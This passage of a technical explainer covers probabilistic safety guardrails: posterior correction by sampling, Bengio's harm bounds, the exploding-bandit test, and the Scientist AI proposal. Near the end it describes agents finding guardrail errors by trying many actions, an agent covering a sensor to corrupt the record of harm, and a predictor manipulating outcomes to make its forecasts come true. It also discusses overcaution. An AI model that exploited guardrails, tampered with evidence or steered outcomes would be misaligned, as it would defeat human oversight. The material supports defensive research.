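These searches still need a way to reach the missing modes. Local search finds C only if the intermediate theories score well enough for the search to keep them. Otherwise it gets stuck, as an ordinary Markov chain does. A developer can run many searches from different starting points for weeks before deployment, which makes finding the missing modes more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

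Falet and colleagues turned the ratio that MCMC uses into a training loss. Their method, Δ-AI, changes one variable in an object and compares the ratio of the scores before and after the change with the corresponding ratio of the network's probabilities. If theories A and C differed in only one variable, the ratio of their scores would be 14, whereas the network in the earlier example has a ratio of 149. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of these ratios, which is 5.6. The evidence cancels, as it does in MCMC. If each variable interacts with only a few others, the ratio involves only those few, so the method doesn't have to generate a complete object for every update.

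The researchers tested Δ-AI on networks of binary variables whose distributions have sharply separated peaks. They compared it with 10,000 chains of Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that updates one variable at a time. Training Δ-AI took less time than the chains needed to mix, and the trained sampler could then produce new draws with little compute. But the reference samples came from very long Gibbs runs, so these tests cover only distributions that MCMC can eventually sample. Δ-AI also becomes less efficient if each variable interacts with many others, as could easily be the case in a detailed theory of the world.

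Falet and colleagues also used amortized samplers while training a model of handwritten digits with 164 hidden variables. GFlowNet-EM, an earlier method, similarly alternates between training a GFlowNet to infer the hidden variables and updating the model. In the digit experiment, Δ-AI converged fastest and Gibbs sampling was third slowest. Amortization suits this task because the model changes throughout training, so the sampler has to infer the hidden variables repeatedly.

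### Monte Carlo methods for language models

A language model can compute the probability of any finished text, so a developer can run MCMC on its reasoning without fine-tuning it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this for the power distribution, which is the low-temperature distribution over complete texts from the section on language models, with the power 1/T written as α. The chain keeps the beginning of an answer, uses a model to rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) explains that the algorithm works block by block, choosing a random place to start rewriting after it generates each block.

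If the original model does the rewriting, the acceptance rule above becomes

probability of accepting the new text = min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^(α − 1))

With α = 4, the chain accepts every rewrite that is more probable than the old text and one in eight of those that are half as probable.

According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), MCMC lets models trained without reinforcement learning match, and sometimes beat, models trained with it on maths and science questions. But the MCMC steps have to run one after another, and *Power-SMC* (2026) reports that MCMC slows the model down about tenfold.

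Several papers from 2026 try to speed this up or explore more widely:

- *Scalable Power Sampling* replaces the chain with direct generation, which reduces the waiting time more than tenfold. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes this as an approximation based on sampled continuations.
- *Power-SMC* develops many answers in parallel and is up to 17.6 times faster than MCMC, with equal or better accuracy.
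- *Sample Where You Struggle* uses the model's uncertainty about the next token to choose where to rewrite.
- *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs one chain at a low power, which explores freely, and another at a high power, and lets them swap answers.

However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that the MCMC and parallel methods don't converge to the power distribution and instead search for probable answers. Fine-tuning models to sample from the power distribution directly, a form of amortization, approximated it more closely but gave only modest gains that depended on the model. Generating several answers and selecting one worked at least as well. The benchmark gains are therefore poor evidence that any of these methods samples accurately.

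The power distribution is also the wrong target for a guardrail. With α = 4, it would change the posteriors of the valve theories from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00003, and lower the estimated risk from 0.042 to 0.010. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* notes the related danger that repeated answers can agree and still be wrong.

The same kind of chain can target a posterior over missing text instead. In the plant log example, the model would propose candidates for the missing sentence, and the acceptance probability would depend on how probable the ending is after the new sentence compared with after the old one. The chain would almost always accept "A pipe burst", but the model would propose it only once in a hundred tries.

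Sequential Monte Carlo can direct the search earlier. It extends many partial texts one token at a time, regularly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains a "twist" function to estimate how promising each partial text is. In the plant log, the ideal twist would favour sentences that start with "A" over those that start with "The", because "A pipe burst" makes the loss of pressure likely. With this twist, 83 per cent of the completed sentences would be "A pipe burst", which matches its correct posterior probability. Without guidance, there would be a 92 per cent chance that none of eight sentences was "A pipe burst".

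This method also provides upper and lower bounds on the normalising sum, which researchers can use to estimate a sampler's divergence from the target in both directions. That makes it better at detecting missing modes than a check based only on the sampler's own draws. But the upper bound requires an exact draw from the target. A developer can get one by letting the model write both the missing sentence and the ending, but that draw is exact only for the ending the model wrote, not for the one in the real log.

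The choice between Monte Carlo and fine-tuning depends on the number of queries. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 5 seconds and MCMC takes 50. If fine-tuning takes 82 minutes, like the maths run described in the section on language models, it saves time overall after about 110 queries. If a faster parallel method takes 6 seconds, fine-tuning saves time only after about 4,900 queries. The parallel method still uses more computing power per query, because it generates many texts for each one.

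### Likelihoods and deadlines

All of these methods must evaluate the prior times the likelihood, or another score used as the target. Language models can supply such a score, but many simulators can't. A developer with only a simulator could train a second network to approximate the likelihood, but the importance weights would then include that network's errors, and a high effective sample size would show only that the two networks agree.

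| Method | When most of the computing happens | Can the steps run in parallel? | Can it find a theory the network has dropped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | At run time | Yes | No, unless some draws come from elsewhere |
| MCMC started from network draws | At run time | Only across chains | Only if a chain can reach it |
| MCMC or local search during training | Before deployment | Only across searches | Only if a search can reach it |
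| MCMC on a language model's text | At run time | Only across chains | No network to correct, but the chain can miss theories too |

The 9,500 weighted draws in the valve example would take 95 seconds on one processor, at the first section's rate of a hundredth of a second per theory, but just under a second on a hundred processors. The 17-minute chain from that section would still take 17 minutes on a hundred processors, because each step depends on the one before. Importance sampling is therefore the better correction for a check that has to finish within a second or two.

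MCMC is more useful outside that deadline. Before deployment, it can search for theories that the network should learn. After deployment, a developer can run long chains overnight on a sample of the day's decisions, starting some of them far from the network's draws, and use any theories the chains find to retrain the network. This can reveal dropped theories that the importance weights never would, but it can't reverse a decision the system has already made.

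## How does a posterior become a decision to allow or block an action?

A guardrail needs a decision rule as well as a posterior. The simplest is the averaging rule, which blocks an action if the posterior predictive probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it allows the system to open the valve at the water plant, because the averaged risk is 0.042.

If the posterior is exact, the averaging rule minimises the expected loss. If blocking an action has a loss of 1 and harm has a loss of 10, the appropriate threshold is 0.1. Opening the valve then has an expected loss of 0.42, which is less than the loss from blocking, so the system should open it. But if theory C is true, the real risk is 0.60. Bengio and colleagues therefore looked for rules that bound the risk under the true theory, even when that theory has a small share of the posterior. They proved one bound for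 independent data and another for data that depend on earlier actions.

### A bound for independent data

Proposition 3.3 in their paper assumes that the observations are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm probability that theory predicts, and selects the theory with the largest product. It blocks the action if the selected theory's harm probability exceeds the threshold. For the valve, the products are 0.007 for A, 0.005 for B and 0.030 for C, so this weighted-maximum rule selects C. It blocks the action because C's harm probability of 0.60 is above the threshold of 0.1.

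The proposition guarantees that, after enough data, the selected theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory τ*. The proof starts from Doob's consistency theorem. If there are countably many theories, no two of them give the same distribution over observations, and τ* has a positive prior, then the posterior concentrates on τ*. From some point on, τ* has the highest posterior. Write h(τ) for the harm probability under theory τ, and τ̃ for the selected theory. Then

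P(τ* | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*)

The left inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the right one because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough. Each observation raises the log of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two theories' predictions. Suppose C is true and each observation favours it over A by 0.05 log units on average. A starts 14 times as probable as C, so C needs about 53 more observations to become equally probable. If an unlucky run of data pushes C's posterior below about 1.2 per cent before then, the rule selects A and allows the action.

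The requirement that theories predict different observations also matters. In the earlier pump example, passive data can't show whether speed drives pressure or the reverse. Setting the speed to 2 carries a risk of about 25 per cent under one theory and 2 per cent under the other. If the riskier theory has a prior probability of 5 per cent, passive data will never change it. Multiplying each theory's probability by its risk gives about 0.013 for the riskier theory and 0.022 for the safer one, so the rule selects the safer theory however much passive data is collected.

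### A bound for data that depend on earlier actions

An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it observes next. Proposition 4.5 does not assume i.i.d. data, and it allows theories that make identical predictions. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if any theory in this plausible set gives a harm probability above the threshold.

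In the valve example, the set always contains A. It contains B if α is at most 0.26, and C if α is at most 0.05. With α = 0.1, the highest harm probability in the set is B's 0.02, so this plausible-set rule allows the action. With α = 0.015, the set includes C and the rule blocks the action.

The developer also chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × P(τ*)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the plausible set contains the true theory at every step. The highest harm probability in the set is then never below the true one. Each valve theory has a prior of 1/3, so a 95 per cent guarantee (δ = 0.05) requires α below 0.0167. A value of 0.015 meets this condition, while 0.1 gives a guarantee of less than 70 per cent.

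The proof works because data from the true theory rarely make that theory look very improbable. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Suppose two theories have equal priors, so W starts at 2. The true theory gives an alarm a probability of 0.5, and its rival gives it 0.9. If the alarm sounds, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.357 and W rises to 2.8. If it doesn't, the posterior rises to 0.833 and W falls to 1.2. Under the true theory these outcomes are equally likely, so the average of W is still 2. In general, W never rises on average when the data come from the true theory.

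By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that never rises on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a stock price. If the price had more than a 5 per cent chance of rising twentyfold at some point, an investor could buy now, sell at that point and expect a profit, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. Applied to W, the inequality means that the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If it doesn't fall that far, it stays above α, and the true theory stays in the plausible set. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in that set, because the combined posterior it must be compared with can't exceed 1.

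The guarantee covers every step and every proposed action at once and requires no minimum amount of data. The paper also gives a weaker bound, which divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ × P(τ*). For the valve, this bound is 1.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The proof relies only on the theories whose posterior is at least α, and there can be at most 1/α of them. A developer could therefore skip the ranking and keep just those theories without weakening the guarantee.

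### How a small posterior error changes the decision

These results assume the exact posterior. Suppose a network instead assigns probabilities of 0.745, 0.25 and 0.005 to A, B and C, as in the previous section. The total variation distance from the exact posterior is only 0.045, but every rule now allows the action.

| Rule | Harm probability used, exact posterior | Decision | Harm probability used, network's posterior | Decision |
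|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.042 | Allow | 0.015 | Allow |
| Weighted maximum | 0.60 | Block | 0.01 | Allow |
| Plausible set, α = 0.1 | 0.02 | Allow | 0.02 | Allow |
| Plausible set, α = 0.015 | 0.60 | Block | 0.02 | Allow |

For any quantity between 0 and 1, the averages under the two posteriors can differ by at most the total variation distance between them. Here they differ by 0.027. A developer who knew that the distance was at most 0.045 could add this margin to the network's estimate. The result, 0.060, is above the correct value of 0.042 and still low enough to allow the action.

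A maximum over theories lacks this protection, because a small change in one theory's posterior can remove that theory from the set. With α = 0.05, theory C is exactly on the boundary. If the network lowers C's posterior from 0.05 to 0.0499, the highest harm probability in the set falls from 0.60 to 0.02, although the total variation distance is only 0.0001.

The developer could lower α to allow for the error. If the distance is at most ε, keeping every theory with an estimated posterior of at least α − ε preserves the guarantee. But with α = 0.015 and ε = 0.045, this cutoff is negative, so the guardrail would have to consider every theory. A limit on the ratio of the two posteriors is more useful. If the network's estimate is always at least a tenth of the true posterior, dividing α by ten is enough, and the guardrail blocks the valve again. However, the checks in earlier sections can't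 establish such a limit for theories that nobody has sampled.

The guardrail also has to find the dangerous theory, C. It needs 598 draws from the network's posterior to have a 95 per cent chance of sampling C at least once, compared with 59 from the exact posterior.

### Searching for a cautious theory

A guardrail can search for dangerous theories directly. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2024) proposes sampling theories from the posterior conditional on the action causing harm. Under the exact posterior, the three theories contribute 0.007, 0.005 and 0.030 to the total risk. Conditional on harm, C's probability is therefore 0.030/0.042, or 71 per cent, and three draws give a better than 95 per cent chance of finding it. Even with the network's faulty posterior, C's probability conditional on harm is 19 per cent, so 14 draws are enough, compared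 with 598 without the conditioning.

A GFlowNet could learn to do this, with prior × likelihood × harm probability as its reward. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low temperature to concentrate the search further. At a temperature of 0.5, C is sampled 92 per cent of the time. This helps with the weighted-maximum rule, which uses the largest product. The plausible-set rule uses the most harmful theory among those whose posterior is above a cutoff, and Bengio and colleagues say this set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

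If the search finds no plausible theory that predicts harm, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. Bengio distinguishes missing modes, which are plausible theories that the network fails to find, from spurious modes, which are implausible theories that it treats as plausible. A spurious mode that predicts harm may lead the system to block a safe action, while a missing mode can make it confidently wrong about a dangerous one. To find missing modes, he suggests also sampling from a more exploratory network. A mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts harm above the threshold would remove the doubt about the search, but he presents it as a research direction, not an existing method.

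The search required by the theoretical guarantee gets harder as the number of theories grows. Bengio suggests representing theories as computer programs, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. If the true theory takes 100 bits, about thirteen characters of text, its prior is about 8 × 10^-31. A 95 per cent guarantee then requires α below 4 × 10^-32. With a lot of data, few theories may remain above that cutoff, but the search must still be able to find every one that predicts harm.

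### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a reward. There are ten arms, each with ten random yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden vector of ten binary digits determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each pull adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible vectors is a theory, and all have the same prior. The agent usually picks arms with a high expected reward, but not always.

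If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which the researchers count as a death. They set the limit to the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. An arm with an average reward of 4 therefore explodes on almost half of its pulls, and one with an average of 2 on fewer than 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues compare this conflict between reward and safety to the conflict between profits and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

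Over 10,000 episodes, a benchmark guardrail given the true theory allowed almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 0.1. Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk to the same level. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent risk of death, would lead to a death 93 per cent of the time.

Under the averaging rule, the agent never died at low thresholds but often died at higher ones, and it generally earned less reward than the benchmark. The plausible-set rule's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rejected few arms, so the agent died often. The agent also earned more reward, until early deaths began to reduce it at a threshold of 0.1. With α near 0, the rule rejected almost every arm, and both deaths and reward were low. With intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging rule, sometimes better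 and sometimes worse. The weighted-maximum rule was about as cautious as the plausible-set rule with α near 0, although the data violated its assumptions.

The 95 per cent guarantee requires an α in the very cautious range. With a prior of 1/1,024 and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005. Before the first pull, all theories are equally probable, so the plausible set contains all 1,024. Under one of them, every feature counts, so the highest average reward any theory predicts for an arm is its number of features. At a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail rejects every arm with three or more features. Only about 5.5 per cent of arms have fewer, so in about 57 per cent of episodes the guardrail rejects all ten arms at the start, before the agent has earned any reward or learned anything.

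A larger α avoids this by excluding theories from the set. With α = 0.01, the set initially contains only 100 of the 1,024 equally probable theories, and the code's tie-breaking determines which ones. In a separate test without a guardrail, when α was large, the set's highest harm probability exceeded the true one much more often than the theorem requires, but this good overall rate came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

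The experiment supports the theory and clearly shows the downside of caution, but it did not test amortized inference. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the experiments as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact. A network that misses a few of the 1,024 theories could give quite different results, especially with a small α.

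### Which quantity should the network learn?

A developer could train a network to output the averaged harm probability directly, as a prior-data fitted network does. Jain and colleagues describe a general way to do this with squared error. For each training example, the developer draws a theory from the posterior and uses its harm probability as the target. With simulations, she can instead draw the theory from the prior and generate data from that theory, as in neural posterior estimation. The average minimises squared error, so the ideal output for the valve is 0.042.

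However, squared error is a weak signal about rare dangers. Even the correct answer for the valve has an average squared error of 0.0164, because the theories disagree so much. Leaving out C gives an answer of 0.013, which is less than a third of the correct risk, but this raises the error by only 5 per cent, to 0.0172.

Gorecki, Macke and Deistler (2023), in *Amortized Bayesian Decision Making for simulation-based models*, train a network to predict the expected cost of each action. Their method, BAM, works like this:

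1. Draw unknown quantities θ from the prior and simulate data D.
2. Draw a random action a and calculate its cost, c(θ, a).
3. Train the network to predict this cost from D and a, using squared error.
4. At run time, give the network the real data, compare its predictions for the available actions and choose the cheapest.

The ideal network provably returns each action's expected cost under the exact posterior. With the costs given at the start of this section, it would output 0.42 for opening the valve and 1 for blocking that action.

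Gorecki and colleagues compared BAM with neural posterior estimation followed by an average over posterior draws. They used two simple statistical problems, an epidemic model and a predator–prey model, with between 500 and 100,000 simulations and ten test observations for each. The methods performed similarly on the simple problems, though posterior estimation was slightly better on one. BAM did better on the epidemic and predator–prey models, and on the epidemic model posterior estimation often needed ten times as many simulations to make equally good decisions. The number of draws had little effect, so the difference came from errors in the estimated posterior.

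This is good evidence that learning the cost directly can be easier than learning the whole posterior. But the tests used single numbers as actions and only ten observations per task, and none involved a rare catastrophe. BAM also requires the developer to set the costs before training. If the cost of harm turns out to be a hundred times the cost of blocking, rather than ten times, a BAM network trained on the old costs needs retraining, while a posterior can be reused.

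*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) trains a network to output the best action by minimizing the expected posterior loss. *The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes a broader framework in which the developer designs the simulated world and chooses a decision criterion, which need not be recovery of the posterior.

| What the network learns | Ideal output for the valve | Enough for the averaging rule? | Enough for the cautious rules? |
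|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior over theories | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | Yes, after averaging | Yes, with a search for harmful theories |
| Averaged harm probability | 0.042 | Yes | No |
| Theories conditional on harm | C 71 per cent of the time | No | Helps the search, but posteriors are still needed |
| Expected cost of each action | 0.42 to open, 1 to block | Yes | No |

The averages are easier to learn and less sensitive to small errors in the posterior, but the cautious rules depend on information about individual theories, which amortized inference estimates least reliably.

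### Too much caution

A guardrail that blocks everything never underestimates a risk. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that such a guardrail can satisfy a statistical safety certificate for agents that use software tools. Ray adds that blocking an action can change what the agent proposes next, so a developer can't always determine a guardrail's drawbacks from records of an agent that ran without one.

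Caution can also prevent the system from learning. In the bandit, if the guardrail rejects every arm, the agent never collects the rewards that would rule out the most alarming theories. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first of their open problems. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, which would give the agent data it can't safely collect itself. This seems promising for routine tasks, but the demonstrations may provide little evidence about actions the mentor never takes.

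### A true theory outside the prior

Both bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, argues that this requirement undermines the guarantee. To check it, a developer would have to know that the system's theories include an accurate model of everything relevant to harm, which is close to the problem the guardrail was supposed to solve.

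Bengio and colleagues partly address the case where the true theory is missing. They show that for i.i.d. data, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the closest theory can be wrong about harm. Suppose a dangerous situation makes up one observation in 10,000, and a theory gives harm a 1 per cent probability there instead of the correct 30 per cent. This error lowers the theory's average log-likelihood by only about 0.00008 nats per observation, so slightly better predictions of ordinary events can easily outweigh it.

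Bengio's other answer is to use a very broad prior that covers programs of any length and includes the theories people have already written down, so that the system would miss only theories that humans also miss. This makes the prior more likely to include the truth. But spreading the prior over more theories leaves less probability for each, which lowers the α that the guarantee requires and makes the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues also hope to derive bounds from partial theories, but have not yet done so. With such bounds, no single theory would have to describe the whole world correctly.

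### An agent that exploits errors

An agent can find the guardrail's errors without intending to, just by trying many actions. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows one dangerous action in 1,000. If an agent proposes 1,000 different dangerous actions and the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the guardrail allows at least one. An agent trained to get its proposals accepted could find an error in far fewer attempts. Ray also finds that calibration on ordinary cases doesn't carry over to inputs that an attacker has rewritten.

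Training the guardrail's own network may add to the problem. The abstract of Bengio's talk *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds* (GS AI seminars) raises the question of whether this training could create loopholes that make the network underestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues have no correction for such errors yet, but Bengio's earlier post suggests using more computation for difficult decisions, by continuing to train the network at run time or by sampling to estimate its error. That would help with errors that the samples reveal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the training concern by giving the predictor no reward for the consequences of its outputs, as the next section explains.

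An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when a leak occurs, and another predicts when the sensor records one. While the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish between them. If the agent covers the sensor and a leak follows, the record shows no leak, and the posterior shifts toward the theory about recordings.

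Bengio and colleagues answer that, with a small enough α, the plausible set is very likely to contain both theories until the sensor first fails. If the theory about real leaks also treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to cover the sensor. But the guardrail has to recognise that first attempt, because a successful one would corrupt the data it uses to judge the next.

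## How does the Scientist AI proposal rely on amortized inference?

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would predict what is true and what an action would cause, without pursuing goals of its own. Its main component is a neural network that approximates a Bayesian posterior, so it could make the errors described in the earlier sections.

### From theories to statements

Bengio's 2023 blog post *AI Scientists* describes two networks. One samples theories from an approximate posterior, and the other learns from the first to answer questions, such as how likely an action is to cause major harm. The system rejects the action if this probability is above a small threshold. Bengio wrote that larger networks and longer training are guaranteed to bring the answers closer to the exact Bayesian ones, but the gap can stay large in practice. DAG-GFlowNet, one of the four works he cited as encouraging,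 produced an approximation far from the exact posterior on data from 11 proteins.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a research plan. LawZero, a nonprofit with Bengio as its scientific director, now develops it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) gives a non-technical overview, and the later *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues) gives a formal treatment.

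In the 2026 version, the main network, called the Predictor, no longer outputs whole theories. It takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For the water plant valve, the ideal answer to "opening the valve will cause harm" is 0.042, the average over the three theories. The Predictor could also give the probability of theory C, the dangerous one, but only if it is given the statement that theory C is true.

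### Facts, claims and latent statements

Before training, a step called contextualization marks each record as an observation or a claim. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results count as observations. Almost everything else becomes a claim with a source and a date. If a manual describes a valve as safe to open, the data set records only that the manual describes it that way. "The valve is safe to open" remains a latent statement, meaning that it is true or false but the data don't include the answer.

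This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people. A language model trained on ordinary text learns what people would write, and Bengio and colleagues worry that it also picks up their goals and deceptions. The Predictor would instead treat the text as evidence about why someone wrote it. For example, ten people might report that the valve is safe because it is, or because they all copied the same manual.

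Outside science, however, most records are claims, so the network would see few plain facts during training. A second model, the Explainer, must therefore propose the content of each claim as a latent statement, and the Predictor must give it a probability. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network will then learn to estimate whether a statement is true, not just whether people say it. They argue that one fact can explain many records, so using it compresses the data better. Their argument is plausible for a common poison, which leaves evidence in many places, but less so for a rare hazard that hardly anyone has written about.

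### One pass or an average

A developer trains the Predictor once on a fixed data set. New sensor readings go into the context of a query, so the network doesn't need retraining.

Bengio and colleagues require the training loss to be zero only when the network matches the exact posterior, but they don't give a complete loss for statements in natural language.

The Predictor can answer a query y in context x directly, with one pass through the network. It can also average over latent statements z that the Explainer proposes:

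Q(y | x) ≈ sum over z of Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

Q stands for the Predictor's own probabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as an amortized proposal model. It serves a similar purpose to the language models that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned to sample reasoning, except that the Predictor must evaluate each statement the Explainer proposes.

Suppose the Explainer proposes "theory C is true" for the valve. The Predictor assigns this statement a probability of 0.05, and assigns harm a probability of 0.60 if C is true and 0.0126 if C is false. The weighted average is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.0126 ≈ 0.042. With an exact posterior, the direct answer would also be 0.042, because by the law of total probability the average equals the direct answer for any choice of z.

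A trained network has no such guarantee. If its direct answer is 0.013, as if theory C were left out, the disagreement with the average of 0.042 reveals an error. But if the network also gives theory C a probability of only 0.001, the average falls to 0.013 too, so the two routes agree and are both wrong. The Explainer may also never propose theory C, and then the disagreement might never appear.

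Averaging also takes longer. One latent statement has only two cases to average over, but twenty have over a million combinations of true and false, so the system has to sample some of them. With 30 samples, there is a 21 per cent chance that theory C is true in none of them, in which case the estimate is again 0.013.

### Do current language models agree with themselves?

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether the two routes agree in seven current language models, none of which had Scientist AI training. Each problem contains a set of records, such as a fault inspection log or the track records of several news sources. The model answers each question about a problem in a separate conversation, so it can't see its earlier answers.

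In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Based on the records, the probability that one source, the *Gazette*, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each model for all of these probabilities and compared its direct answer for the overall probability with the weighted average computed from its other answers.

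The table gives the differences in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Near 50 per cent, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The middle column estimates how much of the disagreement remains when the questions are reworded. This estimate is a root-mean-square over a smaller set of problems, so it can exceed the average in the first column.

| Model | Average gap between the two routes | Gap that persists across wordings | Average error of the direct answer |
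|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two best models are off by less than 2 percentage points on average, which is good for models without special training. The persistent gap is clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. For the other three, the data are too limited to tell.

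The gaps were tiny on most problems that stated every number. They were largest when the records used words such as "usually" and the question combined several claims, reaching 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900.

A large gap between the two routes' answers was a useful warning sign. When they differed by more than 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they differed by at most 0.1. This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

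The averaged answer, though, was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This is a problem for the Explainer, which is supposed to improve predictions by averaging. Scientist AI training might change that, but these results can't show whether it would.

The test also leaves out the cases that matter most for a guardrail. Potash kept only problems in which the answer and the latent probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9. The valve example would be excluded because theory C has a probability of 0.05 and the risk of harm is 0.042. The questions also listed the latent possibilities, so no model had to generate a dangerous explanation itself, as the Explainer would.

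### When the guardrail withholds an answer

A program called the scaffold queries the Predictor and decides what to release. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, for example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

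The formal rule compares the risk of answering with the risk of abstaining. It withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm after answering − log-odds of harm after abstaining ≥ α

where α is a threshold set by the designers. If the risk after abstaining were 5 per cent in the toxin example, the difference would be 2.1, which is about an eightfold increase in the odds.

The same rule can control actions if there is a safe default. Suppose leaving the valve closed carries a risk of 0.01 and α is 1. Opening it carries a risk of 0.042. The log-odds of the two risks differ by 1.47, which exceeds α, so the guardrail blocks the action. If the Predictor has dropped theory C, the difference is only 0.24 and the guardrail allows it.

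This is a form of the averaging rule from the last section, so it lacks the bound on the true risk that the cautious rules have. Bengio and colleagues recommend lowering α to allow for estimation error. How far to lower it depends on how large the error could be, and they leave a method for estimating that to future work.

### A Predictor with no stake in the outcome

A forecaster can also make accurate predictions by manipulating the outcome. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then plays badly on purpose. A Predictor whose forecasts affect the world could learn to do something similar if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after release.

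The proposal therefore requires training to be consequence-invariant. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they may not reward it for causing particular effects. They also may not choose between versions of the network based on how accurate each version's forecasts prove after deployment, but they may add the recorded outcomes to the data for a new training run.

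The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetries between possible futures. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. If the two directions are equivalent under the prior, a consequence-invariant Predictor can't push the number toward +5 from both sides, because any push toward +5 must have an equal mirror-image push toward −5. The symmetry doesn't rule out every hidden goal, because the Predictor could still push the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image.

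The exact posterior has this symmetry, but a partly trained network probably won't. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it only of the training process, which must not favour a network over its mirror image. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

### The safety theorem

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, and the main theorem bounds the probability of this. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of this event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. This increase is calculated under the exact posterior.

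The theorem groups all possible Predictors into bands with similar training losses. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when a network's initial weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This bound holds because the dangerous fraction is at most C × R in every band, and so also on average. The proof requires that C is finite and that training never produces a network that had zero probability at initialisation.

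The theorem doesn't show that C × R is small, and nobody can compute either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, a fraction of 10^-20,000 would make all 10,000.

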